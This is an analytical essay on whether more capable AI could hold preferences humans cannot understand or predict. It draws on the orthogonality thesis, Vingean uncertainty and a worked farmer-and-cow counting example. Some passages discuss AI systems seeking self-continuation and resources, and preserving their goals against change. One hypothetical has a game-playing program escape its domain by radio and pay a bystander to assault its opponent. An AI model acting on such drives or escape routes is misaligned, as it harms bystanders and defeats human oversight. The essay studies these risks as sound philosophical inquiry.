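# Why Smarter-than-Human AI Might Have Preferences Humans Cannot Understand

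## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI far more capable than its makers might want things they could not understand. Writers on advanced AI usually reach this worry in two steps. The first is that a more capable agent can want things that a less capable one cannot conceive of. The second is that a less capable observer has trouble working out what a more capable agent wants. Anyone who accepts both has some reason to fear that advanced AI could pursue goals that humans can neither anticipate nor check.

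The argument puts humans in roughly the position of a cow watching a farmer fill in a tax return. The cow can see the farmer and may have learned that a seated farmer brings no hay. But to understand what the farmer is doing, it would need the concepts of a state, a tax year, a debt and a penalty, which it cannot get by watching longer. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used tax returns as an example of a goal that people pursue because it serves their other goals, since filing averts trouble that would interfere with them. The farmer may ultimately want food and a quiet life, which the cow wants too, and then the cow fails to understand only the means. If the farmer instead wants the farm to carry the family's name a century from now, the cow fails to understand the end as well.

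### Terms

An *agent* is anything that steers towards some outcomes and away from others. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, suggests as a rough test that something has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. The test works only for someone who can see that the outcomes are similar. A cow watching a farmer file a tax return on paper one year and by computer the next would not recognize that the farmer had done the same thing both times.

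The *observer* is the less capable party who tries to work out what the agent wants. Agent and observer each have an *ontology*, the set of concepts in which they describe the world, and an *outcome space*, the set of situations they can tell apart. The *capability gap* is the difference between what the two can each represent, predict and plan. Capability here is broader than what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Müller and Cannon (2021) find that the standard argument for existential risk from AI shifts between two notions of intelligence. It uses a general notion to claim that machines will surpass humans and an instrumental notion to claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal. They argue that if both premises use the same notion, at least one is false. It is easy to make a similar mistake when arguing about what capable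 agents can want, because an agent can get better at planning without gaining anything new to want, as a chess program does when it searches ten times faster.

A *preference* is a disposition to choose one outcome over another. A *final preference*, which most of the literature calls a final or terminal goal, is for something the agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental preference* is for something that helps the agent get something else. An agent's *possible preferences* are all those it is able to hold, given what it can represent, and its *actual preferences* are the few it does hold. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, a paper on the concepts inside language models, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that a system with $N$ internal states admits $2^N$ ways of dividing those states into two groups, most of them arbitrary and unused by the system. Similarly, a long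 list of possible preferences is weak evidence about an agent's actual preferences.

A preference is *legible* to an observer who could state it correctly and use it to predict the agent's choices. The farmer's wish to avoid a fine is legible to an accountant but not to a cow. An observer can also meet one condition of the definition without the other. Pierucci and colleagues describe how researchers might locate a pattern inside a model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what the pattern distinguishes. That knowledge would be useful, but it would not be enough to make a preference legible.

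### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. It contradicts many people's expectation that a more intelligent mind would want better, or at least more sensible, things. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at every point. Bostrom's examples include imaginary superintelligences whose goals are to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or fill the future with paperclips.

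Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defends the claim by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning questions, so its odd goal need not make it stupid. Armstrong puts the burden on doubters, arguing that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have some goal G must also think that a highly motivated human society, with a million years and huge resources, would fail to design one. Armstrong exempts goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, for instance because it needs twenty years to check what its goal is.

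The best-known philosophical objection starts from the idea that some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them. John Danaher, whose review of Bostrom's later book appears in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 online reading-group thread, explains that if intelligence brings more true beliefs, and moral truths are among those that motivate, then a sufficiently intelligent being would act morally. Bostrom had already replied that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral facts, or could have other desires strong enough to override moral motivation. This reply seems sufficient to defend the possibility of a highly intelligent agent that does not act morally, though it depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence.

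The thesis claims only that something is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, which implies nothing about how easy they would be to build. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise says that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. Readers often take the thesis to claim more than this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the possibility claim from the claim that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and both from the much bolder claim that an agent's intelligence gives almost no information about its motives. In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. With different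 wording, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. These samples cannot show how common the confusion is, but they suggest that it exists.

Some criticism of the thesis actually targets the bolder claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence has built-in values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be a good reason to expect certain goals in minds that evolved, but it doesn't settle whether other kinds of minds could exist.

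A goal can be strange without being incomprehensible. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that fall on a Tuesday. Nobody shares that indifference, but it is easy to describe, and so is the goal of making paperclips. One of Bostrom's caveats is more relevant to incomprehensible goals. He says a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would demand too much memory. A contributor to the forum discussion *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks a limit of this kind kills the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead", since some goals do not fit into a world-model that is too simple. That is harsh, because Bostrom had already conceded the point, but the limit is real, and the argument about incomprehensible preferences starts from it. The limit applies in only one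 direction. A genius can have a goal as simple as counting sand, but a mind can be too simple to have some goals, as a cow is to want a tax refund.

### The argument step by step

1. Greater capability enlarges the set of an agent's possible preferences.
2. The observer's concepts cannot express some of the added preferences.
3. The observer cannot recover those preferences from the agent's behaviour.
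4. Advanced AI will actually hold some of them.
5. Humans therefore cannot anticipate or check its goals.

No single author sets out the whole argument. Premises 1 and 2 concern what an agent could want and what an observer could express, so their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds an advanced AI. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9* explicitly stated that the range of possible preferences expands, using cows as the example, and Bostrom's caveat about simple minds supports this claim.

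The main sources for the claim that some preferences go beyond the observer's concepts are a computer scientist's thought experiment and the work on language models. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, thinks it likely that a superintelligent AI would have options that humans could not have dreamed of and that fit human concepts awkwardly at best. Pierucci and colleagues consider a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. They write that whether trained models contain any such distinctions is an empirical question. They distinguish this from an AI that outperforms people at recognisable tasks, has goals that conflict with human intentions but that people can describe, or produces ideas that people would probably never have had but can follow once they hear them. None of these weaker cases requires a concept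 that humans lack.

Premise 3, that behaviour will not reveal the preferences, is a claim about the limits of inference. It also does not depend on any prediction about what anyone will build. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) lists limits on deducing preferences among the impossibility results researchers have begun to find for AI.

Premise 4 is a forecast. What AI systems will want depends on how people build and train them, so no argument about the space of possible minds can settle it. Some of the literature that readers might expect to support the forecast instead suggests that AI goals could be easy to understand. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. Humans can understand a simple goal like that. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*,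 a forum post, predicts that competition among self-improving agents will favour goals that involve intelligence, open options and a larger model of the world. Those goals can also be stated in plain English. Someone can therefore believe that AI will be dangerous, and that its goals will be nothing like human ones, without accepting premise 4.

The conclusion inherits the forecast. Take premise 4 away and what remains is that humans *might* be unable to anticipate or check an AI's goals, which is a good deal weaker. The conclusion also outruns its premises in another respect, since behaviour is only one source of evidence. Bostrom names three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue:

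- from the goals that competent designers gave it;
- from the human original, if someone made it by copying a human mind;
- from the instrumental reasons that nearly any final goal creates.

Researchers can also examine a model's internals or ask it about its preferences. An argument that humans cannot understand some of an AI's preferences must show that these methods fail for those too. Even then, the conclusion would not necessarily extend to the AI's other goals.

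### Three kinds of ignorance

Discussions of the subject often confuse three problems: not knowing what an agent will do, not knowing what it wants, and being unable to understand what it wants even when told. These problems have different remedies, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

An observer can know an agent's goal without being able to predict its next action. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the examples of the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero, whose developers could not predict the next move but could predict that the program would try to win. The general claim that a lesser intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one is called Vinge's principle. The paper distinguishes unpredictability from incomprehensibility, and its definition of unpredictability explicitly allows for known final goals. An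 AI's surprising actions are therefore no sign that its preferences are hard to understand.

An observer can know a good deal about what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine. They could recognise its hard metal pipes and superconducting cables as good engineering, and conclude that its builders were highly intelligent, without any idea of what the machine was for. Bostrom similarly argues that almost any final goal would give a future AI reason to stay in existence and acquire resources, so an observer who knows nothing of the goal can still expect both. In cases like these, the missing fact may be quite ordinary, and the machine's builders, for example, might supply it in one honest sentence.

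No such sentence exists for the cow. Conitzer's thought experiment aims to illustrate this deeper failure. Ants have managed to align humans with their interests, and the humans greatly enjoy spearing anteaters that threaten a colony. So the humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants, for the pleasure of killing them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. But the humans' final preference, to see anteaters dead, is close to one that the ants wanted them to have. The ants cannot understand the plan for satisfying it. The story shows an illegible instrumental preference serving a fairly legible final one, as when a farmer files a tax return for the sake of a quiet life.

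Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility has a similar gap. He claims that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some AI decisions. Such an explanation might involve billions of contributing factors, or a proof too long for anyone to survey. But the reasons for a decision can be complex even when the final preference behind it is simple. If a superintelligent chess program justified a queen sacrifice in this way, its only final preference would still be to win.

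Premise 2 supports the argument only if some final preferences are themselves beyond the observer's concepts, and it is impossible to give a direct example of one. Conitzer makes this point about options, noting that a human author cannot describe one that no human could have dreamed of. The same is true of preferences. The argument therefore relies on analogies with cows and ants, which are only as good as the assumption that an AI would stand as far above humans as humans stand above ants. Conitzer grants that this assumption may be wrong, since language, culture and help from AI might take human understanding much further than it has gone so far.

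## How greater capability enlarges what an agent can want

The idea behind premise 1 is much older than AI. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill answered critics who thought that a philosophy based on pleasure was fit only for pigs. He replied that humans are capable of pleasures that pigs are not, and that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. Mill would let people who know both of two pleasures judge which is better, and he thought such people nearly always prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. Hardly any of them, he argued, would agree to become a pig or a fool, even in return for every satisfaction a pig or a fool can have. Mill wrote that if the pig or the fool disagrees, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".

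Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better than others. Premise 1 relies only on his starting point, that some minds cannot have certain pleasures at all. A pig cannot prefer a sound argument to a fallacy, because it hears both as noise. This is true whether or not the pig is missing anything worthwhile.

Mill's test also requires judges who know both sides, and it is doubtful that Socrates knew the pig's. He knew what it was like to eat and sleep, but he never smelled a field as a pig smells it. If a pig can tell apart two patches of soil that smelled the same to Socrates, it can have a preference between them that he could not. So a more capable mind may have additional preferences but still lack some that a simpler mind can have.

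*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003), an essay in favour of using technology to enhance humans, describes the ways of life open to animals as a subset of those open to humans, which are in turn a subset of those open to enhanced "posthumans". Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophies or societies, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that human biology is free of similar limits. Humans may therefore be unable to form a realistic idea of what posthumans would care about. The comparison shows only that this is possible. It makes it unlikely that humans are at the top of the scale, but it doesn't measure how much lies above them.

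The same essay mentions animals that have sonar, a magnetic sense or a sense for electricity, which suggests that the animal region is not entirely inside the human one. A bat can prefer one echo to another when a human hears neither. But a human with a microphone and a screen can tell the two echoes apart and come to prefer one, without sharing the bat's experience. Nesting is therefore a reasonable picture of what agents can represent with the help of tools, which is what Premise 1 is about, but a worse picture of what they can experience.

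Bostrom compares the limit on human understanding to people's inability to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. People can define such a sphere in a line of algebra, but they lack the brainpower to picture it. He doesn't claim that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence in a human language could express. The essay therefore supports the claim that some preferences would be too much for a human mind to take in, but not the stronger claim that nobody could put them into words.

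He adds a complication from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. By that standard, a posthuman value could already be yours, though you can't yet appreciate it. A preference, in the sense of a disposition to choose, is different, because nobody is disposed to choose an outcome for a feature they cannot detect or conceive of. So Lewis's account gives no reason to think people have preferences beyond their grasp, even though it allows them to have such values.

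### Telling outcomes apart

To prefer X to Y, an agent must be able to tell them apart, because otherwise it has nothing to base a choice on. An agent that can't tell them apart might still end up with X every time if X happens to go with something it can detect. Suppose a cow always drinks from the trough with less nitrate in it because that water tastes better. The cow's preference is for the taste, so it will drink just as readily from another trough whose water tastes as good but contains more nitrate.

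An agent that learns to tell two outcomes apart can come to prefer one of them, but it may not. The same cow may see that one bucket is black and another brown, and not care. Someone who learns what a prime number is can start to want a very large one, though most people who learn it don't.

A new sense, a new concept or a better instrument can expand what an agent is able to want by letting it distinguish two situations it used to treat as one, but greater speed alone does not.

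This limit on what an agent can want is different from a limit on what it can achieve. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9* argued that agents with limited resources cannot follow certain goals, such as computing a thousand digits of Chaitin's constant. The constant is precisely defined, but any given program can compute only finitely many of its digits. An agent may therefore be unable to achieve the goal, but a mathematician who knows the definition can still want the digits and prefer a world in which somebody has them.

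### A worked example

A farmer might track three yes-or-no facts: whether there is hay in the barn, whether the gate is open, and whether the tax return has been filed. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. A cow that tracks only the hay and the gate can tell apart 4. Each of the cow's situations covers two of the farmer's, one with the tax return filed and one without.

A ranking puts situations in order from best to worst and allows ties, which stand for indifference. Two situations A and B have three rankings: A first, B first, or a tie. For larger numbers, pick the group of situations that share the top place, then rank the rest in every possible way. With $a(n)$ for the number of rankings of $n$ situations, and $a(0) = 1$, this gives

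$$a(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, a(n-k).$$

There are 13 ways to rank three situations, allowing ties. With four situations, the top group may contain one situation (4 choices, with 13 ways to rank the other three), two (6 choices, with 3 ways to rank the other two), three (4 choices, with 1 way to rank the last) or all four (1 choice). The total is 52 + 18 + 4 + 1 = 75. Eight situations have 545,835 rankings.

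The cow can express one of the farmer's rankings only if it ties any two situations that look the same to the cow. "Hay, gate open, return filed" must tie with "hay, gate open, return not filed", and likewise for the other three pairs. That leaves four pairs to rank, which can be done in 75 ways. The remaining 545,760 rankings all involve some preference about the tax return, so the cow cannot express any of them.

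Since 75 is about 0.01 per cent of 545,835, someone might conclude that the farmer's actual preferences are almost certain to be beyond the cow. That would follow if every ranking were equally likely, and there's no reason to think so. Most of the 545,835 are jumbles. In one of them, the farmer wants hay only when the gate is open and the return is late, and in all other cases would rather have an empty barn. Restricting the count to simpler rankings changes the result completely:

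| Rankings counted | Farmer can hold | Cow can express | Cow's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings, with ties | 545,835 | 75 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| Rankings with just two levels, good and bad | 254 | 14 | about 1 in 18 |
| Rankings that depend on a single feature | 6 | 4 | 2 in 3 |

All three rows describe the same farmer and the same cow. To choose among the rows, we would need to know how the farmer came to have preferences. For an AI, that requires evidence about its training or measurements like those researchers now make on language models.

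The number of possible rankings also grows with distinctions that nobody cares about. If the farmer starts to notice whether the number of nails in the barn is even, there are 16 situations and about 5.3 quadrillion ways to rank them, though the farmer may want nothing new.

Counting also has the defect of treating a near miss as a total failure. Suppose the farmer cares mainly about hay and the gate, ranks the cow's four situations in a definite order, and uses the tax return only to break ties. Eight situations form 28 pairs. In 24 of those pairs the two situations look different to the cow, and a cow that knew that order would predict the farmer's choice correctly. It could go wrong only in the other four. Yet counting still includes the farmer's ranking among the 545,760 that the cow cannot express.

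The example shows only that an agent that can draw more distinctions can have new preferences, and that an observer who cannot draw those distinctions cannot state those preferences. Both points hold regardless of how likely an agent is to have such a preference.

### How much an agent can store

What an agent can want depends on more than the number of distinctions it can make. Bostrom's caveat about very simple minds rested first on memory, but he added that for an agent to have a motivation, the motivation may need to be part of how the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. So a thermostat with the tax code stored on an unused chip would not have preferences about taxes.

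Research on representing preferences shows how severe the memory limit is. The simplest way to record how much an agent values various bundles of goods is a table with one entry per bundle. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that with 20 goods such a table can have over a million entries, because there are $2^{20}$ possible bundles. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), a paper on combining several agents' preferences, likewise finds it infeasible to list every outcome once there are more than a few features.

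The same arithmetic applies to an agent that gains more concepts. Storing an arbitrary ranking of the situations that 20 yes-or-no features generate would take about 2.5 megabytes. With 40 features it would take about 5 terabytes, and with 100 it would take far more than all the computer storage on Earth. Humans and language models both track many more than 100 features of the world, so they can't hold most of the rankings their concepts allow, only those with a pattern that allows a shorter description. For example, a preference for hay whatever the state of the gate takes one line, because it doesn't have to be repeated for every combination of the other features.

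Some of this limit would remain at any level of capability. Researchers who study fair division often use a cake to model something that can be cut anywhere. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* observes that no finite language can describe every preference an agent might have over a cake. So any agent with finite memory, however capable, could hold only some of the possible preferences. A more capable agent usually has more memory and can hold more of them.

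The memory limit that supports premise 1 also contradicts a literal reading of the orthogonality thesis, on which every level of intelligence could go with every final goal. If that reading were true, greater intelligence would add nothing to what an agent could want, and premise 1 would be false. The 2014 blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* argues that Bostrom's qualifications defeat the thesis as he stated it, but defends a revised version, that possible minds vary in their final goals much more than experience with humans and animals suggests. Premise 1 is compatible with that version.

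### The 2014 exchange

The commenter in *Superintelligence 9* who used the example of cows argued that humans can have goals a cow cannot conceive of, and that in the same way a superintelligence is *likely* to have goals humans cannot fathom. This argument goes beyond premise 1 because it moves from what humans can want to a forecast about superintelligence.

Another participant asked whether the commenter meant final or instrumental goals. The participant granted that instrumental goals would probably get more complicated as agents devised more involved schemes, though people could usefully predict where the schemes would lead without understanding them in detail. But the participant saw no particular reason for final goals to get complicated, since a mind as intelligent as a human could care about nothing for its own sake except food and sex.

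The commenter meant final goals, and asked how anyone could be sure that a mind far beyond the human level had no such reason. The participant thought this followed directly from the orthogonality thesis. An agent must be able to model a goal to some degree to hold it, so its intelligence may set a maximum on how complex its goals can be, but it sets no minimum. The participant could easily work out what a cow is trying to do, and could have pursued the same goals if built to want only those.

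The commenter did not see how this answered the question, and asked how humans would know that a superintelligence's goals have no reason to get complicated if humans are simple agents by comparison and not intelligent enough to consider highly complex goals. Nobody replied to this point.

The participant was right that a superintelligence could want something simple, and the commenter never denied it. But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it cannot show that there is no reason for goals to get complicated. The commenter's question doesn't support the forecast either. People may well overlook a reason that a more intelligent mind would see, but that possibility isn't evidence that the reason exists.

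A simple goal is not necessarily one that humans could understand, though both also wrote as if it were. In the example of the farmer and the cow, a farmer who cares only about whether the tax return has gone in has one of the six simplest preferences, yet the cow cannot express it. Simplicity depends on the concepts available to the agent, and a goal that takes one word in the agent's terms might take vastly more in the observer's. So humans might not be able to understand a superintelligence's final goal even if it were simple by the superintelligence's own standards. The participant's examples, food and sex, obscure the difference between simple and understandable because they are both simple and familiar to humans.

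A longer dispute in the same thread was about whether new possibilities would change what an agent wants. One participant thought that the goals of an arbitrary superintelligence might well be unpredictable, but that people could understand the goals of one they had built, because they would know what they had asked for. The commenter objected that an AI might modify itself many times and not keep its original goals. The participant found this "farcical", arguing that if an agent wants X and sees that an improvement would stop it wanting X, it will look for a different improvement.

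The commenter replied that self-improvement could change goals as a side effect, if only because there would be many more goals to consider. The commenter gave the example of a man with a severe intellectual disability who wants little except to eat, sleep and avoid pain, but has a faint wish to become more than he is. If magic turned him into a genius, would he still want only those few things? The participant answered that the man had always had other goals but had lacked the experience to be aware of them. The participant admitted that if a mind can be too limited ever to trigger some of its own values, a naive reading of an AI's code would not be enough to determine what it values. The participant then narrowed the claim to AIs that are intelligent enough to improve themselves without changing their goals, and that do not aim to change them.

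The commenter expected a large enough boost in intelligence to change even one's final values, and rejected the idea that goals are stored until something activates them. The participant, who never reached agreement with the commenter, suspected that people who say their final values would change don't know what those values are, and would be more attached to them if they did.

Which of them is right probably depends on how the agent's mind works. If its final goal is a fixed formula that it consults, new concepts could give it better ways to satisfy the formula without altering it. The man in the example instead has vague wants, which new concepts allow to become wants for new things. In either case, new concepts expand the range of preferences an agent could have, but it gains a new preference only if something in it responds to the new distinctions.

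### Reasons for preferences to narrow

An agent might even come to want fewer things as it gets more capable. Bostrom argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to keep their present final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve something if it continues to want it. One exception he lists is when storing or processing part of a goal takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. The agent then has a reason to discard that part. For example, an AI with detailed preferences about gardens on a planet it will never reach might do better to delete them and free the memory.

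This pressure may not grow with capability. A more capable agent may be better at spotting idle parts of its goals, but it also tends to have more memory and can reach more kinds of situation, so fewer parts are idle. The pressure works against preferences that take up a lot of space and rarely matter. A preference for one new and important feature takes up very little, so the agent could keep it even if no observer understood the feature.

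Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization*, describes a different way for values to shrink. He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, a single value that includes many of the others.

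Two pressures shape the process in Ngo's account, one towards simplicity and the other, which he calls conservatism, towards preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Most people don't become utilitarians, because they would have to give up too many of their intuitions. Nor do people feel much urge to systematize their taste in food. Ngo warns against reading too much into the moral examples, and thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do. They have less need to, because human brains face tighter limits on size and data than artificial neural networks do.

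Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. A preference for money would earn as much reward as the broader preference, and might replace it if the narrower preference were simpler. The two processes can combine. If an agent merges all but one of its values into a single principle, the remaining value becomes disproportionately complex to represent, and the agent may lose it altogether.

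Systematization reduces the number of final values, but it can increase the number of situations in which the agent has a preference. Utilitarianism, for example, gives clear answers in cases where ordinary moral intuitions give none. An agent with one broad principle might therefore have preferences about many outcomes it would never have considered before.

A simpler set of values is not necessarily easier for an outsider to understand. Ngo argues that what counts as simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. If an AI had concepts that humans lack, the principle that best summed up its earlier values might use one of them. Ngo does not make that claim himself, and the systematized values he worries about include gaining power over the world and influence over humans, which people understand very well. He doubts that AIs would end up with extremely simple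 and absurd-looking goals, such as filling the universe with molecular squiggles, because an earlier version of the AI would regard such a goal as alien and resist the change. A superintelligence would also still have concepts at many levels, so "maximising human flourishing" might be nearly as simple for it as a goal about molecules. Overall, his account makes it somewhat more likely that an AI's values would be describable in human terms.

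### What survives of premise 1

Storage demands and systematization don't refute premise 1, because both concern the preferences an agent actually has rather than those it could have. An agent that deletes a preference to save memory, or absorbs it into a broader one, was still able to hold it. So the range of preferences open to an agent can grow even if it ends up with only one.

A better challenge is that an agent can lose the ability to make certain distinctions. Mill considered people who seem to give up higher pleasures for lower ones as they get older. He described the capacity for nobler feelings as "a very tender plant", which soon dies in most young people if their work and company don't exercise it. These people lose the ability to enjoy poetry, not just their interest in it. Similarly, a neural network may lose an old skill while it learns a new one. An agent could then become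 more capable overall and still be unable to have some preferences it could have had before.

Premise 1 therefore needs conditions. Greater capability enlarges the set of possible preferences when it adds new distinctions, the agent keeps the old ones, and the agent has enough memory and processing power for the new ones to affect its choices. Under these conditions, the premise follows almost directly from what it takes to have a preference, so it is hard to deny but supports very little by itself. It gives no grounds for expecting a more capable agent's preferences to be complex or strange.

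In the farm example, premise 2 followed from premise 1 because the cow's concepts stayed the same while the farmer's multiplied. Humans are better placed than the cow if they can learn a more capable agent's new distinctions from the agent itself or find them with instruments, as they did with bats' echoes. The more of the agent's concepts humans can acquire, the less premise 1 supports the rest of the argument.

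## Why a weaker observer cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but may predict their results

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with a recollection by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Early in his career, he published a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer had boosted, but he never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge says writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. A writer can announce that a character is a genius, but then has to think up whatever the genius says. Writers can cheat a little, for instance by spending a month on a reply that the character gives at once, but that doesn't supply ideas they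 could never have had.

Vinge's principle applies the same idea to real agents. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves. Its programmers also gave up that ability when they built a program that played better than they did.

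Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that a weaker observer cannot predict a smarter agent's actions if the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the observer has no machine to help. A reader of the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue could calculate 200 million moves a second. At one move a second, a person would need more than six years without sleep to reproduce one second of its search. Anyone who finished would also be playing as well as Deep Blue, though far more slowly, so predicting its moves would still require matching its skill. The condition about machines matters more for AI, because developers can run a copy of their AI to see what it does in a given situation, provided they can reproduce the situation.

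### Predicting the result

An observer who can't predict a smarter agent's actions may still predict their result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, but he would still bet on Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city can't guess each turn, but can be confident of arriving. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get them to their flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for the state of mind in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's next action, but more sure of the eventual outcome, as the agent gets smarter.

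Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that unintelligent systems can also have predictable results without predictable behavior. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, though nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. Another said that a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. The thermostat is a fair comparison, since its actions also depend on the result it is set to produce. A third reader explained why the pinball is different. If you knew the odds of every bounce, you could work out from those alone that the ball would reach the bottom. But you could not work out that Kasparov would win from the odds you would give to each of his moves, unless you also knew that he was trying to win.

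### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty makes the same point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. At every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If the observer has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. An observer who predicted Deep Blue's moves better would make RandomBlue play better. In both cases, the observer gives the two programs the same probabilities for the next move but expects their games to turn out very differently.

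Suppose that at each turn the observer assigns a combined probability of 2 per cent to moves that are in fact blunders. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from the observer's probabilities, then has a 55 per cent chance of playing at least one blunder over 40 turns. The observer's uncertainty has no effect on how often Deep Blue itself blunders.

When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the observer should therefore expect the game to go worse than before. Deep Blue compared this move with all the others, including the one the observer thought best, and rated it highest, so the move probably has some merit that the observer missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer should expect to win sooner, because the lottery has probably landed on a move that the observer was right to think bad.

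Kasparov may have mistaken a random move by Deep Blue for an intelligent one. Near the end of their first game in 1997, which Kasparov was winning, the machine abandoned a move that would have prolonged the game and played a terrible one. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio piece by Foo (2014), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, says a bug made it move at random. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. The writer Nate Silver, quoted by Boyd, has argued that the move convinced Kasparov of the machine's superior intelligence.

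Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called this theory ridiculous. But by Greengard's own account, Kasparov made a similar mistake in the second game. He resigned in a position he could have drawn because he assumed the computer would never have allowed a draw. Similarly, someone who sees an AI do something strange can't tell from the action alone whether the AI is carrying out a plan nobody else has thought of or malfunctioning.

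### Options the observer cannot imagine

In chess, an observer can at least list the legal moves, but in other domains a smarter agent may use options that never occurred to the observer. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as uncontainable when an observer can't hold its possible strategies in mind. The usual cause is superior intelligence, but an agent that is less competent overall can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to think about.

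An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts that the observer doesn't, and can use them in ways the observer wouldn't recognize as solutions even if shown them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But they wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know how compressing and expanding a gas can move heat. They would see what the machine was for only once someone switched it on and it cooled the house.

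How far an agent can surpass its observers depends on the domain as well as the capability gap. A superintelligence could only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knew the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the key condition as a *rich* domain, one where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Guessing a long random password is hard but not rich, because every wrong guess fails in the same way and intelligence doesn't help the guesser get closer.

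A small domain limits an agent only if the agent cannot act outside it. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The real world is a rich domain, and nobody knows exactly how rich. People in the 10th century would have been bad at predicting what 20th-century technology could not do. Some limits still look secure. Yampolskiy quotes the example that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

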